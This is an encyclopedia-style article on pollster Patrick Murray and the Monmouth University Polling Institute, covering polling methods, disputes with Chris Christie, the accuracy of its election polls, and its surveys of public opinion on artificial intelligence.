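# Patrick Murray and the Monmouth University Polling Institute

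## Education, the Eagleton Poll and the founding of the Monmouth institute

Patrick Murray is an American pollster who founded the Monmouth University Polling Institute in West Long Branch, New Jersey, in 2005 and directed it for twenty years. The institute published polls, first on New Jersey politics and later on national elections. Monmouth closed it on July 1, 2025, according to a notice on the institute's archived website. Murray now owns a private firm, StimSight Research, and still polls elections. Insider NJ (2026), a political news site, published a StimSight poll of a New Jersey congressional race in September 2026. His career involved recurring disagreements over whether election polls are worth publishing and whether a university should pay for public polling.

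### From engineering to the Eagleton Poll

Murray went to Lafayette College in Easton, Pennsylvania, thinking he might become an engineer. He was good at mathematics but more interested in politics, and he earned his degree in political science. He then started a doctorate in the subject at Rutgers, New Jersey's state university, where he kept drifting toward research on voting and public opinion. In an interview for Monmouth University's *Opinion Taker. Opinion Maker*, he recalled walking across the street to the Eagleton Institute, which had its own poll, and asking whether it had any work for a graduate student.

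Rutgers scheduled his oral exam for the day after the 1992 presidential election. Murray spent election day among stacks of books, with the returns on television. "That's when I knew I really didn't want to be a political scientist," he told New Jersey Monthly in 2018. He passed the exam but never finished his dissertation, so he holds no doctorate. Some press photo captions call him "Dr. Patrick Murray," including those in Insider NJ's *Former Monmouth University Pollster Launches StimSight Research* and *StimSight Research Receives Highest Industry Honor* (2026).

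Murray stayed at the Eagleton Poll for more than a decade. His teacher there was Cliff Zukin, a Rutgers professor who trained many of the pollsters now working in the national media. The poll appeared in the Star-Ledger, New Jersey's largest newspaper, and much of the polling covered subjects other than candidates. In the autumn of 2003 it reported on civil unions for same-sex couples and on a New York bid for the Olympics. It also found that only one registered voter in ten could say which offices were on the ballot that November, when all 120 seats in the state legislature were up for election.

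An electorate that inattentive is hard to forecast, and conventional wisdom held that Republicans would gain seats because the Democratic governor, Jim McGreevey, was two years into his term. Murray's polling suggested the opposite. Steve Kornacki, then a young reporter for a New Jersey politics site and later a correspondent for NBC News, had called him for insight into the race. Fifteen years later, Kornacki told New Jersey Monthly that Murray's answer was "prescient". Democrats turned a 20–20 tie in the State Senate into a 22–18 majority, according to the encyclopedia article *2003 New Jersey Senate election*, and won 47 of 80 Assembly seats, according to *2003 New Jersey General Assembly election*. Kornacki quoted no figures and was speaking from memory, so his story is better evidence of how Murray won a reporter's trust than of how precise his polling was.

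### Monmouth enters polling

In 2005, Monmouth decided to start a poll. Zukin explained how to set one up and recruited Murray, his former student, to run it. Small universities had started polls before, mostly for publicity, and New Jersey already had the Eagleton Poll and one at Fairleigh Dickinson University.

According to the Monmouth University Polling Institute's *About the Polling Institute*, its mission is to make government more accountable by bringing the public's voice into policy debates. The institute tracked opinion on current issues, involved faculty and students in research, and supplied studies to policymakers. The university paid for it, but media partners and clients also brought in money. The main partner was Gannett, which owned the Asbury Park Press and several other New Jersey papers. One quality-of-life survey of roughly 3,000 residents earned about $100,000, according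 to *The Polling Institute* (2011), an article in Monmouth's student newspaper, The Outlook.

In September 2005, during its first autumn, the Monmouth University Polling Institute interviewed 800 New Jersey adults by telephone about property taxes. Sixty-one percent picked the property tax as the least fair of four taxes, and 83 percent thought politicians' proposals for cutting it were more talk than action. Democrat Jon Corzine and Republican Doug Forrester, who were running for governor, had both made property tax plans central to their campaigns, but 63 percent of residents had heard of neither plan. After interviewers described the plans, 44 percent expected to gain more from Forrester's and 23 percent from Corzine's.

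Corzine won the election six weeks later. That result did not prove the survey wrong, because none of its published questions asked how people would vote, and a lead on the campaign's biggest issue was not necessarily a lead in the race. The survey was an issue poll of all adults, and 151 of its 800 respondents were not registered to vote.

### How pollsters make a poll

A poll begins with a sample. In a probability sample, people are chosen by chance, and every member of the population has a known probability of selection. The Pew Research Center explains the appeal in terms close to Monmouth's mission, saying that wealthy donors can already make politicians hear them, while a random sample gives everyone an equal voice. Telephone polls usually used random digit dialing, in which a computer adds random digits to real area codes and exchanges so that unlisted numbers are included. Pollsters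 can instead draw names from the state's list of registered voters, which shows who voted in past elections but misses people who have just moved or registered. Murray tried both methods, and a mixture, before settling on voter lists for his state and local election polls in 2017 and 2018, as he explained in a survey of pollsters by Keeter (2018), in *Ask the Expert*.

The response rate, the share of people contacted who complete the interview, had fallen below 10 percent by 2018. Question wording and order also affect the result. *A Primer on Pre-Election Polls* (Zukin, 2015) recommends asking the horse-race question, which candidate the respondent would vote for, before any question that might influence the answer. Murray used to sit in New Jersey diners and listen to how people talked about an issue before he wrote questions about it. He worried that if interviewers ask whether the government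 should do X or Y, a majority will choose X, and headlines will report public demand for X even though the respondents may not care about either.

The people who answer a poll never quite match the population, so pollsters weight them, counting some more than others. In Zukin's example, 45 percent of the sample has a college degree, compared with 30 percent of the population. Each graduate therefore counts as 0.67 of a person (30 divided by 45), and everyone else as about 1.27 (70 divided by 55).

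Sampling error remains even after that. The margin of error is the range within which chance alone could move a percentage, usually at 95 percent confidence. For a simple random sample of n people and a result p, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is one half. With 800 people, that maximum is 3.5 points, the figure Monmouth published in 2005. For the 206 Republicans in that survey, it is almost 7. Weighting widens the margin further. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and the sampling method raise a poll's variance above that of a simple random sample. The margin grows with the square root of this factor, so a design effect of 1.5 would turn 3.5 points into 4.2. Monmouth's 2005 figure was not adjusted for the design effect.

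Readers often apply the margin to the wrong number. Suppose one candidate leads by 47 to 44 with a margin of three points. Each percentage could be off by three, and since one candidate's gain is largely the other's loss, Zukin puts the true lead anywhere from nine points to minus three. (The exact calculation gives a slightly narrower range, about 5.7 points either way instead of six.)

Election polls also need a likely-voter model, a rule for estimating who will turn out, because more people say they will vote than do, and nobody knows who the voters are until the election is over. Most public pollsters, according to Zukin, weight a sample of all adults to census figures and then pick out the probable voters. Others decide in advance what the electorate will look like and weight their sample to match. The margin of error does not cover mistakes in these estimates, which can change a poll's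 result. In 2012 African Americans made up about 13 percent of voters, and 93 percent of them chose Barack Obama, who had roughly 45 percent among everyone else. From the same interviews, a pollster who guessed 9 percent for the African American share would have put Obama at 49 percent, and one who guessed 16 percent would have put him at 53.

Murray had to defend both adjustments in public in October 2010, after he published a poll of a New Jersey congressional race that put the Democrat, Frank Pallone, 12 points ahead. In *Patrick Murray needs to go back to school*, a post on a partisan local blog, Gallagher (2010) accused him of bad arithmetic. A reader had multiplied the number of Democrats, Republicans and independents in the sample by each group's preferences and found a lead of less than nine points. Murray correctly replied below the post that the reader had used the unweighted counts,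 which pollsters publish so that others can work out sampling error, while the result was based on weighted counts. Gallagher had complained earlier that the poll assumed the wrong turnout. Murray called this a fair criticism, since no one knew what the November electorate would look like, and he had already rerun his numbers using Gallagher's assumptions.

### Beyond New Jersey

The institute conducted the Pallone poll during its first period of growth. In 2010 Murray polled a few House and Senate races elsewhere in the Northeast. The institute began national polling with the 2012 presidential election, joining a handful of university centers doing such work, according to Monmouth University's *MU's Polling Institute Director Named to PolitickerNJ.com's 2012 Power List* (2012). Murray added more Senate races in 2014. His polling of the presidential primary campaign that began in 2015 made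 him known nationally and earned the institute its first A+ from the website FiveThirtyEight. He continued to use the diner method, traveling to Iowa and New Hampshire to hear how voters there talked. By the end, the institute had polled in more than twenty states.

Murray also worked on exit polls, which are interviews with people who have just voted and so need no likely-voter model. For the 2009 governor's race, in which Republican Chris Christie beat Corzine, he analyzed the New Jersey exit poll for Gannett and for NJN News, a state television service. On the Monmouth University Polling Institute's blog (2009), he criticized the poll's question about voters' top issue, which offered only four choices. He suspected that some voters who cared most about government spending had chosen "corruption" as the closest option. He had urged the poll's organizers to add spending as a fifth choice.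 In federal election years he did similar work for NBC News, according to *Patrick Murray*, a Rutgers University faculty biography. He was in New York analyzing returns for the network on the night Donald Trump won in 2016.

### Disputes with Chris Christie

Christie, governor from 2010 to 2018, became the institute's best-known critic. On his monthly radio program in September 2010, he said that Murray needed to go back to school. According to Gallagher, Christie objected that Murray had included non-voters in a poll of Christie's job approval. The Monmouth University Polling Institute (2010) had interviewed 801 adults, including some who were not registered to vote. Christie's rating was slightly better among all adults, of whom 45 percent approved of his work and 38 percent disapproved, than among registered voters, of whom 44 percent approved and 40 percent disapproved.

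The quarrel intensified when Christie ran for president. In May 2015 he told a television interviewer that New Jersey voters who said he would make a bad president only said so because they wanted to keep him as governor. Murray tested that claim in a poll that summer. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said Christie would not make a good president, and interviewers asked them what they meant. Five percent of this group agreed with the governor's explanation, while about nine in ten said they really thought he would be bad at the job.

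Later in July the institute published a New Hampshire poll with Christie at 4 percent and Trump in first place at 24. The Outlook's *Christie Takes Jab at Monmouth University Poll* (2015) quotes Christie as saying the poll "was created just to aggravate me" and reports that he asked whether anyone was on the edge of their seat waiting for it. The Washington Examiner's *Christie attacks pollster who found him trailing in N.H* reports that he also cited Murray's tweets and called him the least objective pollster in America on the subject of Chris Christie. Murray answered that criticism from politicians meant the institute was having an impact. Monmouth University (2015) issued a statement defending the institute as independent and non-partisan, and ended it by promoting the university's athletics and "magnificent coastal campus".

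*So long Chris, and thanks for all the juice* (Murray, 2018), a farewell column written as Christie left office, gives figures that fit poorly with the charge of bias. Excluding his first month in office, the lowest disapproval any pollster found for Christie was Monmouth's 16 percent in February 2013, when his handling of Hurricane Sandy had made him popular. Monmouth and Quinnipiac University both found his lowest approval, 15 percent, in 2017. Murray compiled the figures himself, but from published polls. He also thanked the governor, because Monmouth's media coverage had soared after the remark about the edge of the seat.

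Christie returned to the subject in November 2021, after Democrat Phil Murphy was re-elected governor. In Fox News' *Chris Christie blasts partisan NJ pollster after tight governors race*, he called Murray a "Democratic hack operative" and said that Monmouth's last poll had hurt the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, by discouraging his donors and voters in the final days. This time he could point to a real error, because the poll had put Murphy 11 points ahead and Murphy won by three.

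## How accurate Monmouth's election polls were and how they were rated

Analysts usually measure an election poll's error as the difference between a candidate's lead in the poll and that candidate's lead in the vote. The 2021 poll that Christie attacked was off by almost eight points. By comparison, polls from the last three weeks of American campaigns have missed by an average of 5.9 points since 1998, according to *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*, a review on Silver Bulletin, the site Nate Silver started after leaving FiveThirtyEight.

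### Hits

In the autumn of 2013, Monmouth's final polls came within one point of the result in New Jersey's special U.S. Senate election and within two points in its governor's race, according to the university's own release celebrating Murray, *Polling Institute Director Patrick Murray Named to PolitickerNJ's Annual Power List Again* (2013). A year later, the institute's polls were within a point of the results in the New Jersey and Georgia Senate races, judging by the poll margins in Ballotpedia's *Monmouth University Polling Institute*.

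Monmouth's results in the 2016 presidential primaries were mixed. Murray told Monmouth University that his polls had picked up wins "that nobody else picked up", citing Bernie Sanders's victory in Oklahoma. In Iowa, however, Monmouth's last Republican poll had Donald Trump seven points ahead of Ted Cruz, and Cruz won by three. Its last Democratic poll there had Hillary Clinton five points ahead of Sanders, and she won by a fraction of a point.

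Primaries are harder to poll than general elections because fewer people vote and supporters switch easily between candidates of the same party. In the 2020 primaries Monmouth's average error was 7.5 points, which was still the lowest of any firm that released at least five primary polls, according to Monmouth University (2020).

Murray's best-known success in New Jersey was polling the 2017 governor's race. An early October poll showed Phil Murphy 14 points ahead, and he won by 14. Murray later wrote that Monmouth had "nailed" it.

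### Misses before 2021

Monmouth University's (2009) final poll of the 2009 New Jersey governor's race had Jon Corzine ahead of Chris Christie by 43% to 41%. Christie won by 48.5% to 44.9%, according to Akashic's *New Jersey 2009 Governor Election*, a page of official returns, so the poll missed the margin by 5.6 points. That error was within the range chance could produce, since a sample of 722 likely voters could have moved the lead by more than six points either way. Fairleigh Dickinson University's *Tight N.J. Governor's Race in Final Days* (2009) also had Corzine ahead, by one point, and Zogby International's *Poll of New Jersey Likely Voters* (2009) had him ahead by almost three. Monmouth's poll from a few days earlier, which had Christie up by one, was closer to the result than its final poll.

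In 2016, Monmouth's last Pennsylvania poll had Clinton four points ahead, but Trump won the state by less than one point. Murray told New Jersey Monthly that his polls were right in eastern Pennsylvania and the Pittsburgh suburbs but missed traditionally Democratic blue-collar voters in the rural center of the state, who were backing Trump and apparently not talking to pollsters. A national poll in mid-October had Clinton 12 points ahead, and she won the popular vote by two. That poll was taken three weeks before the election, so part of the gap may have been a real change of opinion.

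Monmouth erred in the other direction in the 2017 Virginia governor's race. In mid-October it had the Republican, Ed Gillespie, one point ahead of Ralph Northam, who won by nine. The average of all pollsters also underestimated Northam, by five points, according to Columbia News' *Polls, Politics, and the 2021 Virginia and New Jersey Elections*.

The table compares some of Monmouth's polls with the official results. Polls from early or mid-October are weaker tests of accuracy than those from the final week before the election.

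| Race | Poll published | Lead in poll | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey governor, 2009 | Nov. 2 | Corzine (D) +2 | Christie (R) +3.6 | 5.6 toward Democrat |
| New Jersey Senate, 2014 | Nov. 3 | Booker (D) +14 | Booker +13.5 | 0.5 toward Democrat |
| Georgia Senate, 2014 | Oct. 29 | Perdue (R) +8 | Perdue +7.7 | 0.3 toward Republican |
| Pennsylvania president, 2016 | Nov. 2 | Clinton (D) +4 | Trump (R) +0.7 | 4.7 toward Democrat |
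| Nevada Senate, 2016 | Oct. 18 | Heck (R) +3 | Cortez Masto (D) +2.4 | 5.4 toward Republican |
| New Jersey governor, 2017 | Oct. 3 | Murphy (D) +14 | Murphy +14.1 | 0.1 toward Republican |
| Virginia governor, 2017 | Oct. 17 | Gillespie (R) +1 | Northam (D) +8.9 | 9.9 toward Republican |
| New Jersey governor, 2021 | Oct. 27 | Murphy (D) +11 | Murphy +3.2 | 7.8 toward Democrat |

Polls across the industry were inaccurate in the 2020 presidential election. State polls in the final two weeks missed the margin by an average of 5.1 points, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022). Most were too favorable to Joe Biden.

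Murray investigated the error in Monmouth's own polls by matching its final polls in six states with records of who had voted. In a conference presentation, *If the Polls Ain't Fixed*, Murray (2022) reported that Biden's margin was too high in all six states, even among respondents who did vote. The error ranged from 2.6 points in Arizona to 8.4 in Florida. Even a perfect likely-voter model would not have corrected these polls, because the voters who answered the phone did not represent the electorate.

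The most likely explanation is that some Trump supporters refused to take part because they distrusted institutions. Weighting cannot correct for that if the people who refuse match the people who answer in age, sex, race and education. Murray checked whether other traits, including gun ownership and the partisan lean of their county, would identify them, but found none that worked across the states. He also tried counting every undecided voter as a Trump voter. That brought the polls in Pennsylvania, Arizona and North Carolina close to the results but left those in Florida, Georgia and Iowa well off, and nothing in the data justified doing it.

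### The 2021 New Jersey governor's race

When Murphy ran for re-election against Jack Ciattarelli, New Jersey politicians still considered Monmouth's poll the gold standard, according to the magazine Mishpacha. The magazine also described Monmouth's record in governor's races as basically accurate since 2005, but that overlooks the 2009 race.

For its final poll, Monmouth University (2021) interviewed 1,000 registered voters from October 21 to 25 and found Murphy ahead by 50 to 39. It then estimated the result under different assumptions about turnout. Murphy led 51 to 40 in a traditional likely-voter model, which counted only people who had voted in at least two of the last four general elections and had either already voted in this one or said they were certain or likely to. Other models included everyone but weighted each person between 0 and 1, mostly by past voting, with adjustments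 for motivation and other factors. Murphy's lead in those models ranged from 8 points (50 to 42) to 14 (52 to 38).

Murphy won by 3.2 points. The headline lead of 11 points was 7.8 points too high, and the 8-point lead that Murray called his conservative estimate was 4.8 points too high. The result fell outside the published range. Sampling error could have moved an 11-point lead by about 5.8 points either way, before any allowance for the design effect, so it is unlikely to explain the headline error on its own.

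Every other pollster in the comparison below also overestimated Murphy's lead, but by less. Emerson College Polling (2021) had him ahead by six points in mid-October (an error of 2.8 points). In the last week of the campaign, the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll (2021) had him ahead by eight points (an error of 4.8), and Stockton University's *Murphy Maintains Lead Over Ciattarelli in N.J. Governor's Race* (2021) had him ahead by nine (an error of 5.8).

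Monmouth's poll was almost right about Murphy's share of the vote, putting him at 50 percent when he received about 51, but it put Ciattarelli at 39 percent when he received 48. Nine percent of respondents had been undecided, which would explain most of the gap if most of them ended up voting for Ciattarelli. Murray later conceded that an incumbent stuck at 50 or 51 percent against a little-known opponent should have looked weak.

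Murray attributed the error mainly to turnout. In *'I blew it.' Maybe it's time to get rid of election polls*, published two days after the election, Murray (2021) apologized to both campaigns and to the voters, and said that Monmouth had missed a spike in Republican turnout. The following year he checked which of his respondents had voted. The margin among those who had was six points more Republican than among all registered voters in the sample, and it matched the election result. He concluded that the sample had been sound and that the likely-voter model had caused the miss.

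Six points is about three-quarters of the 7.8-point error, but the two figures are not exactly comparable because Murray weighted the sample only by demographic traits in the later analysis, while the published poll had also adjusted for partisanship.

The same analysis suggests that unexpectedly low Democratic turnout mattered at least as much as unexpectedly high Republican turnout. Murray pointed to "soft" Democrats, people who only leaned toward the party's candidate or said they might change their minds. Relative to other voters' turnout, theirs was much lower in New Jersey than in Virginia, which elected a governor on the same day and where the polls did well. Before the election, Murray had said that Ciattarelli could not win without "a pretty sizable collapse of Democratic turnout."

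Murray found no modeling rule that would have fixed the poll in one state without making the poll in the other less accurate. There was a clue in New Jersey, where 27 percent of soft Democrats had told interviewers that they were not motivated to vote, compared with 8 percent in Virginia. But when he removed all unmotivated voters from the model, the New Jersey margin improved by only 1.8 points and the Virginia error grew by 0.9 points.

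### FiveThirtyEight's ratings

Most claims that Monmouth was among the country's best pollsters rest on grades from FiveThirtyEight, the site Silver founded. FiveThirtyEight collected polls from the final 21 days before elections since 1998. It recorded each poll's error, which is the difference between the poll's margin and the actual margin, and its bias, which also shows which party the poll overestimated. If a poll has the Democrat ahead by 11 points and she wins by 3, its error is 8 points and its bias is 8 points toward Democrats.

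Pollsters who take on difficult races would look worse on raw averages, so the site compared each pollster's error with other pollsters' errors in the same elections and adjusted for difficulty. A negative score on this measure, called Advanced Plus-Minus, is good. Hot Air's *Which pollsters to trust in 2018* (2018) quotes a passage in which Monmouth scored −1.5 for the period after the 2016 election, the best of the pollsters Silver compared. The letter grade also depended on methods. In 2016, for example, the site credited pollsters who joined AAPOR's Transparency Initiative or deposited their data in a public archive, according to HuffPost.

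Monmouth entered the list in 2014 with an A-minus. It received an A-plus in 2016, 2018, 2019 and May 2020, and in the last three of those ratings it was one of only six pollsters with that grade, out of about 400 to 450. By March 2021 the grade had slipped to an A, according to Ellis Insight (2021), so the New Jersey miss, which came seven months later, cannot have caused the drop. The grade was still an A in 2022.

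In January 2024 the site, by then called 538, replaced letter grades with stars and changed its rating method. 538's *What are the best pollsters in America?* (2024) explains that half of the new rating combined error and bias, and the other half measured openness. Pollsters earned a point for each of ten kinds of information they published with a poll, such as the exact wording of its questions. Monmouth came fifth of 539 organizations, according to Monmouth University's *Polling Director Murray Named to 2024 NJBIZ Power 100 List*. The change probably suited the institute, which had released the full data behind its failed polls of 2020 and 2021 for other researchers to examine.

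Monmouth's fifth-place ranking from 538 is approximate. When 538 recalculated its ratings 1,000 times, each time with a random subset of each pollster's polls, many pollsters moved a long way up or down the list. 538 advised readers to look at a pollster's general position and ignore small differences in rank.

A high rating does not guarantee that a pollster's next poll will be accurate. Murray compared his A-plus to a baseball player's on-base percentage, since even the best batters fail to reach base more often than they succeed. A grade does describe an average, but polls do better than batters if success means picking the winner, which polls have done 78 percent of the time since 1998. Picking the winner is a crude test, though. Monmouth's 2009 poll failed to pick the winner but was closer to the result than its 2021 poll, which picked correctly. Even a top-rated pollster can later miss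 badly, as Ann Selzer's Iowa firm did. It had an A-plus in 2021, but its polls in the 2023–24 election cycle missed by an average of 12.8 points.

The ratings also covered only part of Monmouth's work, because most of its polls after 2016 were issue polls, which cannot be checked against election results.

ABC News, which owned FiveThirtyEight, closed it in March 2025. Nate Silver had already left and now publishes ratings at Silver Bulletin, which Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2 in annual national pollster* (2026) calls the recognized successor. Silver Bulletin gives Monmouth an A-minus, according to Media Bias Fact Check's *Monmouth University Polling Institute*.

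### The charge of Democratic bias

Like Christie, Hurley thought that Monmouth helped Democrats. In *I Have Little Faith In Monmouth University Poll*, an October 2020 column for a South Jersey talk radio station, he wrote that the poll always seemed to favor the Democratic candidate. He cited the 2009 governor's race and a new poll that had Democrat Amy Kennedy ahead of Congressman Jeff Van Drew, who won the following month.

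Monmouth's polls did not always favor Democrats, as Virginia in 2017 and the Nevada Senate race of 2016 show, but there is better evidence that they tended to. Ballotpedia lists ten results from Monmouth's state polls in the last three weeks of the 2016 campaign, covering races for president, senator and governor. Seven were too favorable to the Democrat and three to the Republican, for an average lean of 2.3 points toward Democrats. The average error, regardless of direction, was 3.7 points, which is good. Ballotpedia's list is a selection, but FiveThirtyEight's larger database showed a similar lean of 2.1 points toward Democrats as of March 2021. All six state polls in Murray's 2020 study also leaned toward Democrats, but their errors probably had a common cause, so they count as fewer than six independent pieces of evidence.

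Most other pollsters also overestimated Democrats when Trump was on the ballot. Silver Bulletin puts the average bias of all polls at 3 points toward Democrats in 2016, 4.7 in 2020 and 2.9 in 2024. In 2018, when Trump was not on the ballot, polls leaned slightly toward Republicans. Monmouth's record therefore looks much like that of other pollsters who had trouble reaching Trump's supporters. The industry-wide bias is a weaker excuse for Monmouth's error in New Jersey in 2021, when it overestimated Murphy by more than its competitors did.

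Media Bias Fact Check rates Monmouth "Left-Center" mainly because of the lean in its polling errors, but a pollster can miss Republican voters unintentionally, so these figures can't establish a motive. The 2021 release also included encouraging results for Ciattarelli. He led among people planning to vote on Election Day, and Republicans were more enthusiastic than Democrats. Murray wrote that critics who suspected an agenda had probably never met a public pollster, since pollsters lost sleep over "simply getting the numbers right."

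## Murray's argument that issue polls are sounder than election polls

Murray's line about sleepless pollsters comes from his "I blew it" column about the 2021 election. In it, he asked whether pollsters should publish horse-race numbers shortly before an election, a more cautious position than the headline's suggestion of getting rid of election polls. He defended the rest of his work, polls of the whole population's opinions, needs and behavior.

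### The argument of the column

A few days after the election, NPR's Danielle Kurtzleben asked Murray why elections were harder to poll than issues. He answered that the first rule is to know your population before you start. A pollster can do this when the population is all adults, because the census counts them and records their age, race and education, so the pollster can weight the sample to match. No such data exist for the people who will vote in two weeks, some of whom have not decided whether to vote.

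Pollsters use likely-voter models to estimate who will vote. Murray conceded that these models misclassify a sizable number of people, since some "likely voters" stay home and some "unlikely" ones turn out. The models had tended to work anyway because the two kinds of error roughly cancelled out, but that did not happen in New Jersey in 2021.

Murray's larger worry was trust. He told Kurtzleben that if misses become more frequent, people on both sides will stop believing any polls, including the ones he considered important. His main example was COVID-19 polling, which he wrote had accurately tracked people's attitudes toward vaccines and changes in their behavior over the previous year and a half. By comparison, "the horse race stuff isn't all that important." Gallup and the Pew Research Center had already given up horse-race polling. Quinnipiac, which had polled New Jersey and Virginia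 campaigns for decades, had published no polls in either state that year. Murray wrote that perhaps this was wise.

He also blamed the way the media used his work. The margin between two candidates "is the least precise thing that polling ever does," he told NBCLX, NBC's news service, yet reporters would report only that margin from a survey of 15 questions. He wondered whether cable news would cover a poll that left out the horse race.

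The point about sampling is hard to dispute, but it explains only some of Monmouth's errors, since the 2020 polls were too favorable to Joe Biden even among respondents who did vote. A sample with too few Trump supporters would also underrepresent them on issue questions, such as those about vaccines. The point about trust is plausible, but Murray offered no data for it. Politicians could also have contributed to the distrust, since Murray told NBCLX that politicians of all kinds attack polls whose findings they dislike.

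### Replies

Candidates will pay for polls whether or not universities publish any. The Democratic Strategist's *Horse-Race Polling Is Not the Problem With Our Politics* (2021), a reply to Murray originally written for New York magazine, predicted that partisan spin and leaked campaign polls would take the place of public polls. Meyer (1990), in *Polling as Political Science and Journalism*, similarly attributed the spread of media polls in the 1980s to editors who no longer trusted the numbers politicians tried to give them and began collecting their own. Another column, TVNewsCheck's *Journalists Are Hooked on Polls and They’ll Stay That Way*, pictured editors without polls deciding whom to cover by counting endorsements and yard signs, a worse way to make the same decision.

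Murray raised the danger of spin when Kurtzleben asked what would be lost without horse-race questions, but he said he did not know what would happen. He said the media were responsible for resisting spin, and he was responsible for deciding what information he could stand by. That is a good reason for a pollster to withhold a number he doubts, but it does little for readers who are left with the campaigns' numbers. The Democratic Strategist added that every pollster who withdraws makes the average of the remaining polls less reliable. In 2021, Virginia had more public polls than New Jersey, and its final polling average came within 0.2 points of the result, though two states are not much evidence.

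In the same column, the writer disputed Murray's view of what matters, arguing that who wins an election affects policy far more than any opinion survey does because politicians routinely ignore issue polls. He cited popular proposals on gun safety and drug prices that had made no progress for years. If the writer was right, Murray wanted to give up polls about the more consequential question to protect issue polls, which have less influence.

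Another reply concerns how anyone would know that issue polls are accurate. Pollsters have argued about this almost since the profession began. According to Talking Points Memo's *Election Pollsters Face A Big Test In 2022 After Recent Polling Errors*, George Gallup called election polls acid tests of surveys in general, while his rival Elmo Roper compared them to tearing a telephone book in two, an impressive but unimportant stunt. Gallup's company long held its founder's view, and its *The Pluses of Pre-Election Horse Race Polls* argues that the usual close match between final polls and results helps validate polling as a whole. Kyle Morgan, a researcher with the Rutgers poll, said in The Daily Targum's *Eagleton experts address concerns about poll inaccuracy following 2021 NJ governor race* that pollsters can test new methods only when there is an election.

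Murray's own research is good evidence for this reply. He learned that his 2020 samples had too few Trump supporters by comparing how people said they would vote with official returns. A pollster who had asked only about health care would have had the same faulty samples and no way of finding out. Pollsters can also check answers about behavior, such as smoking or having health insurance, against large government surveys, but they have no such benchmark for opinions. Pew Research Center's *What 2020’s Election Poll Errors Tell Us* defends issue polling but acknowledges that nobody knows for sure how accurate issue polls are.

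Pew's researchers estimated how much a shortage of Trump voters would distort survey results. They weighted the answers to 48 questions from their 2020 surveys in two ways. In one version, Biden led by 4.4 points among voters, as he did in the actual count, and non-voters were evenly split between the parties. In the other, he led by 12, the largest lead in any major national poll late in the campaign, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 10 points among non-voters. The share giving a particular answer differed between the versions by less than one point on average and never by more than three. Approval of Trump's performance, one of the results that changed most, was 39 percent in the accurate version and 36 percent in the tilted one.

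The effect is small for two reasons. First, changing the votes of 38 people in 1,000 turns a 12-point lead into one of about 4 points, so a slightly unbalanced sample can cause a large error in the margin. Second, supporters of the same candidate disagree about issues. Thirty-one percent of Trump's supporters, for example, said that newcomers from other countries strengthen American society.

This is the best evidence for Murray's position, but it depends on the assumption that Trump voters who answer surveys think like those who refuse, which Pew's researchers could not test. If people refuse because they distrust institutions, polls will understate distrust and the opinions that go with it, and adding more Trump voters who are willing to answer will not fix that. Opinions about vaccines, Murray's favorite example of what polls do well, probably depend on trust in institutions more than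 most opinions do.

### Separate questions for each candidate

Murray kept polling elections but changed how Monmouth asked about candidates and presented the answers, as he explained in *2022 Monmouth University Poll Recap* (Murray, 2022). Interviewers asked voters about each candidate separately instead of asking them to choose between two. Monmouth stopped publishing a likely-voter estimate and instead reported results for several possible electorates. The Democratic Strategist had recommended dropping likely-voter calculations the year before. Murray also simplified the weighting. In 2020 and 2021 he had added adjustments meant to capture different types of potential Trump voters, and they had moved the estimates in the wrong direction.

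A poll of Pennsylvania's 2022 Senate race is a typical example. Interviewers asked 608 registered voters how likely they were to vote for the Republican, Mehmet Oz, and, separately, for the Democrat, John Fetterman. Respondents could answer definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not. Monmouth University's *Senate Debate Shows Little Impact* (2022) reports that 39 percent would definitely and 9 percent would probably vote for Fetterman, for a total of 48 percent. For Oz, the figures were 32 and 12 percent, for a total of 44. Fetterman led 48 to 45 among people who had voted in 2020 and 51 to 47 among those extremely motivated to vote. He won the election by about five points.

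Readers could see from this how firm each candidate's support was and how high it might go, since 45 percent of voters had ruled out Oz and 44 percent had ruled out Fetterman. They could also see that the race barely changed across the three versions of the electorate, which a single likely-voter figure would not have shown.

They lost a forecast that could turn out to be plainly wrong. The two totals are not shares of the vote, because a respondent can say "probably" to both candidates. And when a pollster publishes results for several electorates without choosing one, at least one of them will often be near the result. In Monmouth's October 2024 presidential poll, for example, Kamala Harris led Donald Trump by three points among all registered voters, by one point if the 2020 electorate turned out again, and by five among the extremely motivated (Monmouth University, 2024). Murray called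 the race a toss-up, which was sound even though Harris led in every version and Trump won the national popular vote by about a point and a half.

Murray wrote that frustrating the polling aggregators, the sites that average polls, was "just an added bonus." But those sites also grade pollsters, and a result that is hard to average is harder to grade. His new format addressed the complaint about false precision but weakened the outside check that defenders of election polls valued.

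Counting only highly motivated voters did not solve the turnout problem. In 2021, it would have given Monmouth the right margin in New Jersey, a three-point Democratic lead, but it would have put the Republican nine points ahead in Virginia, seven points more than his actual margin. Murray described the measure as worth exploring and "certainly not a panacea."

### How Murray wrote issue questions

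An issue poll does not need a turnout model, but it depends heavily on wording. Murray told Monmouth University that skewed questions produce skewed responses. He thought academic pollsters too often asked about what interested academics, and his visits to diners helped him phrase questions as people would at a kitchen table.

Murray suggested that pollsters who ask whether the government should do X or Y follow up with "How important is that to you? Or do you care?" Many respondents might not care, or might prefer that the government do neither, whatever the headlines reported. He added that few reporters look at how the pollster asked the question.

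Some critics think this problem is much larger than any shortage of Republicans. iMediaEthics' *What Pew’s Defense of Polling Accuracy Tells Us* calls the comparison with election errors a red herring. Most pollsters do not offer "don't know" as a choice, so people who have never considered a subject make up an opinion on the spot, and small changes in wording can then reverse the result. In 2013 Pew found that the public favored the government's collection of phone and email records by 15 points, while Gallup found that it was opposed by 16. An error that large in an election poll would badly damage a pollster's career, but no vote showed which of these two polls was closer.

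### The polls on artificial intelligence

Monmouth's polls on artificial intelligence are a good test of Murray's view because they were the kind he thought sound, with a probability sample of all adults and no election involved. From January 26 to 30, 2023, two months after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT, interviewers telephoned 805 adults and repeated many questions from *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a Monmouth poll of 1,005 adults.

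Monmouth University found that 55 percent of respondents were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44 percent in 2015. Only 9 percent expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41 percent expected more harm and 46 percent expected equal amounts. Fifty-five percent favored a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs and medical devices, and 41 percent opposed one.

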